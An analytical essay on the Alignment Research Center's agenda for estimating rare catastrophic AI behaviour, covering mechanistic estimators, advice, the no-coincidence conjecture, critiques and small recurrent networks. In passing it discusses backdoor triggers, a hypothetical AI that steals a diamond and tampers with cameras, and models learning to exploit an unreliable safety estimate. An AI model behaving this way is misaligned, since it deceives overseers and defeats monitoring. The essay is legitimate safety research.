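The advice $\pi$ may be at most a fixed multiple of the size of the network's weights $\theta$, written $|\pi|\le O(|\theta|)$. ARC's practical reason for this limit is that it wants to train the explanation alongside the network, with each training step taking about as much computation for one as for the other. ARC also argues, on philosophical grounds, that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain far more independent structure than its own size.

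In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano wrote that for a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that can answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to pick out might need another $n$ bits of advice. So the explanation describes the whole network, and the question about catastrophes comes later.

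### The matching sampling principle

ARC needed a standard for judging such explanations, and chose sampling. Neyman and colleagues first posed the conjecture in 2025, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. In the notation of the conjecture, $M_\theta$ stands for the model and the detector together, and $x$ is a string of random bits. (To cover realistic inputs, one can put a generator in front that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals, and count it as part of $M_\theta$.) The first version of the principle says that every network design has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights $\theta$ has advice $\pi$ within the length limit, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$:

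1. $G$ takes time $O(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, or roughly as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is no larger than a sampler would expect from that many runs:
$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$
3. $G$ is mechanistic.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, for example, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. For a network that outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 1/4, so the estimate has to be within half a percentage point. The same estimator has to work for every network of a given design. The advice can differ between networks, but each network's advice has to work for every tolerance.

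Without the third requirement, the principle would be close to trivial, since $G$ could take samples. But ARC has only an informal definition of "mechanistic", a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can classify nearly every algorithm they meet, but not in a way that an outsider could check. The lack of a formal definition matters because nobody can yet write a program to confirm that an estimator obeys the rule.

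ARC uses an example to explain why a mechanistic estimator should be able to keep up with sampling. A circuit has 100 input bits and an average output of 0.49, while a rough argument gives 0.5. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the gap. If the gap is too large to be chance, something must cause it. Some gates may share inputs, as in the three-bit circuit, and the advice can identify them. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit just happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice is then that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator tries all 1,024 combinations.

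The second possibility also shows why ARC only claims to match sampling. Suppose there is time for only 512 runs. The estimator tries 512 of the combinations and assumes the rest split evenly, which typically leaves an error of about 1.1 percentage points. A sampler with 512 runs is typically off by about 2.2 points. The estimator is more accurate, but not by much, because the behaviour it hasn't checked is random and has no structure to exploit.

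Matching sampling would not be good enough for rare catastrophes. If the true probability is $p$, an estimator that answers 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, and the principle allows $\varepsilon^2p(1-p)$. The answer 0 therefore passes until the budget reaches about $1/p$ runs, when sampling would start to find catastrophes anyway. At $p=10^{-18}$, the principle requires nothing useful at any practical budget. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle, and the whole safety application depends on it. So far ARC has beaten sampling on wide networks with random weights, which need no advice.

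### When the advice contains the answer

ARC points out that the first version has a flaw, because the advice can simply be the correct average. The estimator can then copy that number and finish immediately with no error, even though the advice explains nothing.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the network and to fix the advice before anyone picks one. The network now takes two inputs, a context $c$ and the usual random $x$. For a language model, $c$ might be the start of a conversation and $x$ the random rest of it. The estimator learns $c$ only after the advice is complete, and has to estimate the average output for that context. The second requirement becomes

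$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The advice is too short to list the answers. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ answers, but the advice for a network with a trillion weights is limited to a few trillion numbers. It can work well on most contexts only if it contains information about how the network works.

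The estimator only has to be accurate on average over random contexts. ARC couldn't require accuracy on every context, because a context might be a computer program that the network runs. The estimator would then have to predict the output of any program, including programs that the advice doesn't describe.

This fits awkwardly with the training scheme, where the questions are far from random. One search picks the distribution that maximizes the estimated catastrophe rate, and another changes the model to minimize it. An estimator could be excellent on average and still be badly wrong at the points where these searches end up, and Matolcsi warns that training a model against an unreliable estimate would teach it to exploit the errors. Christiano's extra $n$ bits of advice for an $n$-bit question partly address this problem. They allow for a carefully chosen question, but some program still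 has to find the right bits each time the searches change the distribution or the model.

### Finding the explanation during training

The principle so far says that good advice exists. That is no use to a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has another version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm $T$ starts from a random seed $s$, which settles the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces the network $\theta=T(s)$. The conjecture is that for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes the same seed and produces good advice $\pi=E(s)$, with

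$$\text{Time}(E)\le O(\text{Time}(T)).$$

The accuracy requirement is the same as before, except that the average now runs over seeds as well as contexts.

ARC imagines the two algorithms running side by side. The weights start out random, so there is nothing to explain. Each training step adds a little structure to the network, and the explaining algorithm adds a matching piece to the advice. ARC's 2026 overview compares this, "very loosely", to training a second model that is honest by construction. Whenever the network learned a fact, the explaining algorithm would add it to the advice, so the estimate would account for even a plan based on science unknown to people.

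Cryptography gives a reason to monitor a network's training as well as inspect the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but a program that had monitored the training could have recorded each structure as it formed.

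If explaining a network takes as much compute as training it, the developer's total compute doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. The $O$ in the formula would also allow an explanation that takes ten times the training compute. Matolcsi recalls that ARC had hoped to use only a small percentage of the training compute. He also points out that a company may build its new model on a base model that it trained years earlier, when no explaining algorithm was running. He believed that ARC accepted this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to retrain from scratch.

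His deeper worry was that the explaining algorithm would spend its time on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search for better explanations might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, using far more compute than training the model did, and run out of time before it got to any deception. In 2025 ARC had no solution to this. Christiano replied in 2026 that the problem had largely gone away, because the advice now only has to cover the structure that the network has learned. The estimator handles the endless unstructured details, and gets better at them the longer it runs. Facts about the outside world still need separate treatment, and he agrees that someone has to decide which ones to model.

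Christiano is fairly confident that good explanations exist, but he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than finding the behaviour they explain. He adds that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

### Advice that nobody can check

No version of the principle requires the estimator to check that its advice is true. If the advice is that three conditions are independent, the estimator multiplies their probabilities. ARC thinks this is acceptable, at least when an explaining algorithm produces the advice, and gives two reasons.

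The train-and-explain version already guarantees accurate estimates, on average over seeds, whether or not the estimator can check the advice. Also, some true advice has no short justification. Suppose the training algorithm tries huge numbers of random weight settings and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm has access to this process, but its advice can only state that the average is unusually high, and the estimator has to accept that without checking it.

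ARC considered requiring checkable advice, but the estimator would then need to run about $|\theta|$ times as long. To see why, suppose $\theta$ has $k$ bits and each of its $2^k$ settings gives a completely different random function. The most extreme of these functions will have an average output about $\sqrt{2k\ln 2}$ standard deviations from the expected value, which is 37 standard deviations when $k$ is 1,000. An estimator that uses the fact that the functions are random, but can't receive advice that this one is extreme, makes a squared error about $1.4k$ times the usual size. It needs roughly $k$ times more computing to match the accuracy of sampling. That is infeasible for a network with a trillion weights, as ARC says.

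This is a good argument that ARC can't reasonably insist on checkable advice, but it doesn't show that unchecked advice deserves trust. The guarantee in the first reason is a claim about the explaining algorithm, and someone has to establish it before anyone can rely on it. Checking each piece of advice would then be unnecessary, much as nobody rechecks a calculator that has proved reliable. Even so, the guarantee holds only on average over training runs, and a company releases the model from one of them. If one run in a thousand produced advice that missed something dangerous, the average might hardly change.

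The accuracy requirement wouldn't reliably catch such a failure either. If the advice is that the three one-in-a-million conditions are independent, when they always occur together, the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Yet the squared error is only about $10^{-12}$, which is within the principle's limit for any budget below a million runs.

None of this matters for a checked proof, because the kernel checks every step. ARC's estimator takes the explanation as unchecked advice, much as the mathematicians in Tymoczko's thought experiment accept a result because "Simon says" so. Any confidence in the estimate therefore has to come from confidence in the algorithm that wrote the explanation. The four parts of a safety judgement don't include that algorithm, which is harmless when the proof is checked, but when the advice is unchecked, the algorithm also has to be right.

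Some advice would be easy to check. Hilton's main example of why estimators need advice is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave and that may be impossible to find efficiently. If the advice includes the trigger, anyone can run the model on it to confirm the misbehavior. Advice that omits the trigger is dangerous because it leaves developers with no input to test. Developers could also compare the estimates with sampling results for events common enough to sample. This would expose an explaining algorithm that is generally poor, but not one that fails only on rare events.

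ARC has one idea for making part of the advice checkable. The advice would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network's weights. The estimator would run the program, confirm that it produces exactly $\theta$, and then apply a method that works for any program with no further structure to find. This check would reject a false description but not an incomplete one, because the estimator has no general way to confirm that no shorter program exists. In its 2026 overview, ARC still calls this sort of compression its best guess at how to communicate structure, but says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator needs advice.

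People might at least be able to read the explaining algorithm. Christiano hopes that gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train the networks, will also find the explanations, in which case the code might be no longer than an ordinary training script. But an engineer can read every line of a training script and still have little idea what the trained model will do. People who read the explaining algorithm would learn just as little about the advice it produces, unless someone had also proved that the advice is good.

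## Whether every striking regularity has a short explanation

An estimator that takes in unreadable advice is useful only if good advice exists. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, every network has good advice no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. This claim comes from an older idea about mathematics, part of which ARC turned into a precise conjecture in 2025.

### Gowers's principle

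Mathematicians are confident that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (a 2025 post by Eric Neyman) attributes an explanation for this confidence to the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who argued that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, someone should be able to explain why. Nobody has seen any sign of such a reason, so mathematicians assume that the digits are evenly spread.

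A reason in this sense can fall short of a proof. Up to a given number, there tend to be slightly more primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but the proof Neyman mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Gowers's principle also differs from induction. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, induction would lead us to expect a similar excess in later digits. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might not apply to later digits.

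ARC applies the principle to neural networks. A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in the weights accounted for it. So ARC expects the weights to contain a complete reason for the model's performance, whether or not a person could follow it. Other researchers told ARC that they didn't share this intuition, and the principle was hard to debate because it was informal. Neyman's post therefore offers a formal version for a simpler kind of object.

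### A coincidence made of bits

The simpler object is a reversible circuit. Each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit just shuffles the list of possible bit strings. Take a reversible circuit $C$ whose inputs and outputs are both strings of $3n$ bits. It has the property $P(C)$ if none of the inputs ending in $n$ zeros leads to an output that ends in $n$ zeros too. The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm $V$, which receives a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

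1. For all $C$ for which $P(C)$ is true, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ with $V(C,\pi)=1$.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

"Polynomial" means the running time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, which rules out trying every input.

With $n=3$, the strings have nine bits, and 64 of them end in three zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of the 64 has a 1 in 8 chance of landing on another string that ends in three zeros. About eight of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly $(7/8)^{64}$, or one in 5,000. With $n=10$, there are about a million such inputs, each with a chance of 1 in 1,024, and the probability that all of them miss is around $10^{-445}$. In general it is

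$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

A property with probability $10^{-445}$ can still occur by chance if there are enough circuits. In Neyman's suggested design, a circuit has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and each gate shuffles the eight possible three-bit strings in one of 40,320 ways. For $n=10$ that makes more than $10^{4,600}$ circuits, so a great many should have the property by chance. But as $n$ grows, the probability falls much faster than the number of circuits rises. By $n=17$, the expected number of circuits that have the property by chance is below $10^{-15,000}$.

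At every size, some circuits have the property. The reason is obvious for the circuit that flips every bit, because it turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every other circuit with the property also has it for a reason, and that a short string can convey that reason.

Hilton used the same kind of counting to answer a commenter who argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, giving as one example a simple program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. Hilton replied that if ten bits are enough to specify a possibility with a 1% chance, about ten of the 1,024 possibilities should occur, and none of them needs a reason. ARC's claim covers only coincidences that would be too unlikely however many possibilities there were to choose from. This reply deals with the arbitrary programs, but it doesn't address the commenter's other suspicion, based on an analogy with Gödel's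 theorems, that any formal system for giving reasons must miss some of them.

These probabilities assume that a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle. Gowers conjectured that no efficient test can tell the two apart. According to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026), the conjecture was still wide open in October 2026, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP. ARC needs only the much weaker claim that $P(C)$ is rare, and says it would probably abandon its own conjecture if that claim turned out to be false.

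### What the verifier guarantees

If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC believes is false. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. The 100% version would require $V$ to separate every circuit that has the property from every circuit that lacks it, while the 99% version only requires $V$ to detect structure that most random circuits don't have and that might produce the property.

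Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and shuffles the other $2n$ at random. Only $2^n$ different cases matter, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating the property, so the property holds with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. Some of these circuits have the property by luck, with no further explanation. $V$ must accept those, and the same advice will make it accept others that lack the property.

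Unlike a proof checker, $V$ can accept a false statement, because its acceptance means only that the circuit has the sort of structure that could make the statement true. That would make it a poor safety certificate. An estimator with the same advice could do better by giving an estimate such as 37%, which is one reason ARC wants numbers from its explanations.

ARC first considered a version of the conjecture about circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could recognize those by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. ARC also tried a version about networks of points and links. If three groups of 10,000 points are linked at random, with a chance of about one in 100 for each pair of points in different groups, the links should form about a million triangles, give or take a thousand or so. More than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved a no-coincidence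 principle for this case, but considered it uninteresting because such networks have too few kinds of structure.

There is little evidence that every striking regularity in reversible circuits has a short explanation. Neyman reports that when ARC generated small circuits with the property, the reason was immediately obvious. He expects the same of large ones, mainly because of Gowers's intuition. According to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

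The conjecture may be impossible to settle. If it is true, ARC expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Refuting it with explicit examples looks just as hard. As one commenter pointed out, anyone who proved that a whole family of circuits had the property could give that proof to the verifier as advice. Neyman agreed, but noted that an indirect refutation could show that counterexamples exist without identifying any.

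### The same question for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a version of the conjecture closer to AI. They needed random neural networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, as a random circuit's are. Whether a very wide network's outputs are nearly independent depends on its activation function, the fixed rule each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

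The most familiar rule, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't work. Two unrelated inputs produce sums with a correlation of 0 in the first layer, 0.32 in the second, 0.49 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. A deep network with this rule therefore gives almost the same output for every input. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation falls towards zero exactly when the rule is nonlinear and its average output is zero for inputs from a standard bell curve. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, and so does ReLU with about 0.4 subtracted from its output.

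They then propose a conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $n$ outputs. The supposedly rare property is that no input makes every output negative, but as printed this isn't rare. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of making every output negative, so if the outputs are independent, about 37% of networks should have the property. The verifier can't accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture is easy to repair, for instance by considering only half of the outputs.

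Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. If ARC's original version is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect to find some inside AI models. That inference seems too quick, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, and a single family of bizarre circuits that no training process would produce could refute it. A proof of the conjecture would also be limited evidence, because the conjecture doesn't specify how to find the advice.

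### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi left ARC because he had become sceptical of its agenda, and he explains his doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He calls the no-coincidence principle the agenda's cornerstone. ARC's researchers tested the principle on famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a simple informal reason for them. He still finds the principle dubious, though not absurd.

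His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians have built Hadamard matrices of size 100, even though a rough count suggests that large ones shouldn't exist. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly 50 places about 8% of the time, and a grid of that size has 4,950 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of size 100 would be around $10^{-2,430}$.

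Their constructions give a good reason for size 100 and many other sizes. Nobody at ARC could find a simple reason that covers every size, even though most mathematicians believe the conjecture. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC is "sort of committed" to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi finds this an awkward belief to base an alignment plan on.

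Matolcsi is more worried about what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nobody could deduce American political history from the weights alone. An explanation therefore has to take some facts as given, but if it can take "the model behaves nicely when asked" as given, it explains nothing that matters for safety. In 2025 ARC had no clear way to decide which facts to allow, and Matolcsi thought this problem was the most likely to make the project fail. One of his former colleagues first suggested that ARC could put the question off, then conceded that no realistic application could avoid it.

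Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system, including why a queen is worth nine pawns in chess. It had once been willing to accept that as a brute fact, which made it hard to say why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't be accepted the same way. Now only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and ARC will prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. The rule is sensible, but ARC hasn't tested it, and Christiano says it can't until it can explain networks that work on purely computational tasks.

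The rule also has to work for models that rely on tools and other agents. Matolcsi points out that people explain why a shop has food by saying that competent staff want to stock the shelves. Someone might likewise explain an AI system that guards a diamond by saying that it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. But that would be equally true of a system that had stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras. He didn't know how much of this kind of explanation ARC could allow. Christiano replies that facts such as "the calculator gives correct answers" belong in the explanation, as learned facts about the environment. He agrees that ARC's methods offer no guarantee about a new AI system that a model builds and hands its job to.

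Matolcsi puts the chance that the ambitious agenda works at about 0%, and says his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He admits that his estimate may sound overconfident, but says he wouldn't raise it just to seem modest. With stakes this high, he says, he would have been obliged to keep working at ARC if he thought success was any likelier.

### Two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the agenda into two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. He argues from experience with experiments that are easy to run but hard to predict, such as simulated billiard balls that drift to one side of the table, or a search program that succeeds 99% of the time when a first calculation suggested 1%. In essentially every such case, he says, people eventually understood enough for their calculations to match the results. Nobody can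 yet calculate how often GPT-5.6 will solve a given type of maths problem, but he thinks this is because the model is larger, not because it is different in kind.

The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He thinks this is less than 50% likely to be true. His evidence is again the history of mathematics, where people found thousands of phenomena by hand and then explained them by hand. In *Explaining computational phenomena*, a talk from late August, Christiano (2026) offers a new formal version of the first bet and argues from the same history that it may be possible to find explanations efficiently.

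The history supports the first bet better than the second. Mathematicians prefer to work on problems that seem to have a satisfying answer, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever improves the model's score. Even in mathematics, people sometimes notice a pattern long before they can explain it, as with the Hadamard conjecture.

There can also be a short explanation that no one can find in the finished network, as with scrambled programs. ARC's plan to monitor training avoids this problem only if the explaining algorithm can detect new structure as it forms.

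A commenter wrote that the plan sounded like a bet on P=NP, the claim that whenever a computer can quickly check an answer, it can also quickly find one. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but "isn't really related to P=NP". He didn't elaborate, but ARC's other views support his reply. If P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP, which ARC believes is false. The second bet is also much narrower than P=NP, because it concerns only behaviour that a training process has already found, and it lets the explaining algorithm observe that process. The commenter was right to suspect that finding explanations is the hard part, and Christiano's own odds are consistent with this.

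Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals roughly a 10% chance, far lower than his odds on the first bet, partly because those goals require more than winning both bets. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions it couldn't answer by sampling. It would also have to finish before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

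## Networks that find the second-largest number

If every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as Christiano is betting, then small trained networks should be the easiest place to find one. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of such networks, the smallest with 8 weights and the largest with 1,408. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights. It put a lot of work into understanding another with 432 weights, but failed.

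ARC thinks interpretability researchers have spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complicated models, compared with partly understanding enormously complicated ones. Exceptions include studies of networks that do modular addition or check whether brackets balance. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand these networks. That seems right for complete understanding, but someone who only wants to know whether a language model is deceptive may never need to know how it compares numbers.

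### The task

ARC has spent the longest studying networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. For 0.4, 1.7, −0.3 and 1.1, the right answer is the fourth position.

They are recurrent networks, which means that they use the same layer of neurons again for each new number. The neurons take in the new number along with their own previous outputs. For a network with $d$ neurons and a sequence $x_0,\ldots,x_{n-1}$, the calculation is

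$$h_0=0,\qquad h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right),\qquad \text{scores}=W^{oh}h_n.$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of the neurons' outputs after the first $t$ numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix $W^{hi}$ holds the weights from the new number to the neurons, $W^{hh}$ the weights from the neurons to one another, and $W^{oh}$ the weights from the neurons to $n$ final scores, one for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has $d+d^2+nd$ weights, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

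ARC draws the numbers independently from a standard normal distribution and asks why each trained network is so accurate. It counts an explanation as complete only if it leads to a good mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. Someone who hasn't analysed the ten-number network could estimate its accuracy at 10%, because there are ten positions to choose from. That is a mechanistic estimate, but it is useless because the true accuracy is 95.3%.

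### Ten weights

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The ten-weight network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC can deduce that rate from its weights.

The first step is to rescale the neurons. Doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it makes no difference to the network's output, so ARC can set the two weights in $W^{hi}$ to exactly $+1$ and $-1$. The other weights then have the pattern

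$$W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-p&q\\r&-s\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+&-\\-&+\end{pmatrix},$$

where $p$ and $s$ are between 0 and 1, $q$ and $r$ are at least 1, and the second matrix shows only signs.

The pattern is easiest to understand if every weight has size 1. The first neuron then ends up with $x_1-x_0$ and the second with $x_0-x_1$, with negative values replaced by zero. Given 3 and 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first number, 3. ARC built this version by hand, and it is always right.

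In the trained network the sizes are not exactly 1. Let $\Delta$ be the second score minus the first. It should be positive when $x_0$ is the larger number and negative when $x_1$ is. Each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero), and while none of them switches, $\Delta$ is a linear function

$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1,$$

with both coefficients positive. If we plot $x_0$ against $x_1$, each such function applies in a wedge with its tip at the origin. There are six wedges, because $x_0$ can be positive or negative, and in either case the network can finish with the first neuron on, the second on, or both.

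Suppose that $x_0$ is positive. The first neuron ends at $x_1-px_0$ and the second at $rx_0-x_1$, with zero in place of anything negative.

- If $x_1$ is greater than $rx_0$, only the first neuron is on and $\Delta$ is negative. This is correct, because $r$ is at least 1 and so $x_1$ must be the larger number.
- If $x_1$ is less than $px_0$, only the second neuron is on and $\Delta$ is positive. This is correct too, because $p$ is at most 1.
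- Between these limits both neurons are on, and the answer depends on how well their weights balance.

The same reasoning works when $x_0$ is negative. So the network can go wrong only in the two wedges that contain the line $x_0=x_1$.

In those two wedges, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line whose slope is not exactly 1 but differs from it by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, a small change in slope turns a line through half as many radians, so each wedge contains a sliver 1/4,096 of a radian wide where the network is wrong. The two slivers add up to 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is $2\pi$ radians, and pairs of numbers from the bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about

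$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction takes a few arithmetic operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. A person can read all four parts of the judgement here, from the question to the verdict.

### Counting the surprise

A correct number doesn't prove that the explanation is complete. To test for that, ARC uses a score called surprise accounting, measured in bits. An event with probability $P$ carries $\log_2(1/P)$ bits of surprise, so a coin that lands heads carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. The score is

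$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term measures how much the explanation has to specify about the network that could have been otherwise. The second measures how much of a coincidence the network's behaviour remains, given the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a compact proof and the looseness of its guarantee, but the two terms can be added because both are in bits.

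The Alignment Research Center demonstrates the method on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin flip, so the 256 possible inputs give a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, but an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. Establishing this requires checking 15 places where a NOT gate might be and 7 pairs of AND and OR gates. With the bit for the last gate, the total is 23 bits, and no surprise remains.

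Half of this explanation gives almost no net saving. Someone who notices the pattern of NOT gates but misses the pattern of AND and OR gates uses 15 bits to describe it and saves about 15, so the total stays at 107.

The method also gives sensible results for networks that have memorized facts. A lookup table is a poor explanation if a general rule would account for the behaviour in fewer bits, but it is good enough if no such rule exists.

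For the ten-weight network, ARC adds up the bits like this:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of the four wedges away from the line | 4 |
| That $a_0$ and $a_1$ agree to one part in $2^{11}$ in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

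Rescaling the neurons adds no bits, because it works whatever the weights are. The surprise given the explanation is close to zero, because the calculation is essentially exact. The third row looks redundant. For example, in the wedge where $x_0$ is positive and only the first neuron is on, $a_0/a_1$ is $p$, and the second row already includes $p < 1$. The other three wedges work the same way, so 36 bits should be enough, though this hardly affects ARC's conclusion.

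ARC considers a network fully understood when it has an explanation whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to choose the network. If training amounted to picking the best of $2^{40}$ random networks, it could have produced about 40 bits of surprising behaviour. An explanation with 40 bits of surprise would then leave no reason to look for a better one. If an explanation had 1,000 bits, some of the facts it left as separate coincidences would have to share a common cause.

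ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization in this case, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal. But ARC inferred the amount of optimization from the same near-equality that takes up most of the explanation, rather than measuring it separately. The claim of full understanding is therefore a judgement, though I think it is a reasonable one here.

### Why checking every piece fails in deeper networks

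ARC's analysis of the ten-weight network was close to brute force, because it went through the wedges one by one. The number of such pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. Roughly, each new number adds a switching point for each of the $d$ neurons, which cuts each existing piece into about $d+1$ smaller ones. The ten-weight network has $2\times3=6$ pieces. The same estimate gives about $2\times5^2=50$ for the 32-weight network and $2\times17^9$, or about 240 billion, for the 432-weight network.

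An explanation that listed every piece would take 240 billion bits, even at one bit per piece. The 432 weights take up about 14,000 bits if each is a 32-bit number, and training can't have put more optimization into the network than its weights can hold. The list would therefore fail ARC's test for full understanding by a factor of millions, even if every line were true.

Going through all 240 billion pieces would also take thousands of times as long as sampling 10,000 inputs, even at one operation per piece. One run of this network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole sample takes about 29 million, and it typically estimates the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

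### Thirty-two weights

The network with four neurons, which takes three numbers as input, finds the second-largest 98.5% of the time. ARC considered even this network too deep for pure brute force, so it looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation replace several. Notes by Jacob Hilton give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computing.

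An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC made many variants of the network by adding random noise to its weights, then averaged the squared error over them. By this measure, the method roughly matches sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the network, but is less sure of this than it was for the smaller one. The researchers used their analysis to build an improved version by hand, which has 99.99% accuracy.

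Still, the advantage over sampling shrank quickly as the networks grew. On the ten-weight network, a few operations matched tens of thousands of sampling runs, but with 32 weights, the two methods were roughly tied.

### A running maximum that people can read

For the 432-weight network, ARC switched to a more traditional kind of interpretability and looked for neurons with a recognizable job, much as other researchers label neurons in large models. It found several. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen, and after rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1. On each new number $x$ they compute approximately

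$$h_2\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2+h_4),\qquad h_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-h_2-h_4).$$

The sum $h_2+h_4$ is the largest number so far (or zero, if all of them were negative). Neuron 2 holds this maximum as it was before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it.

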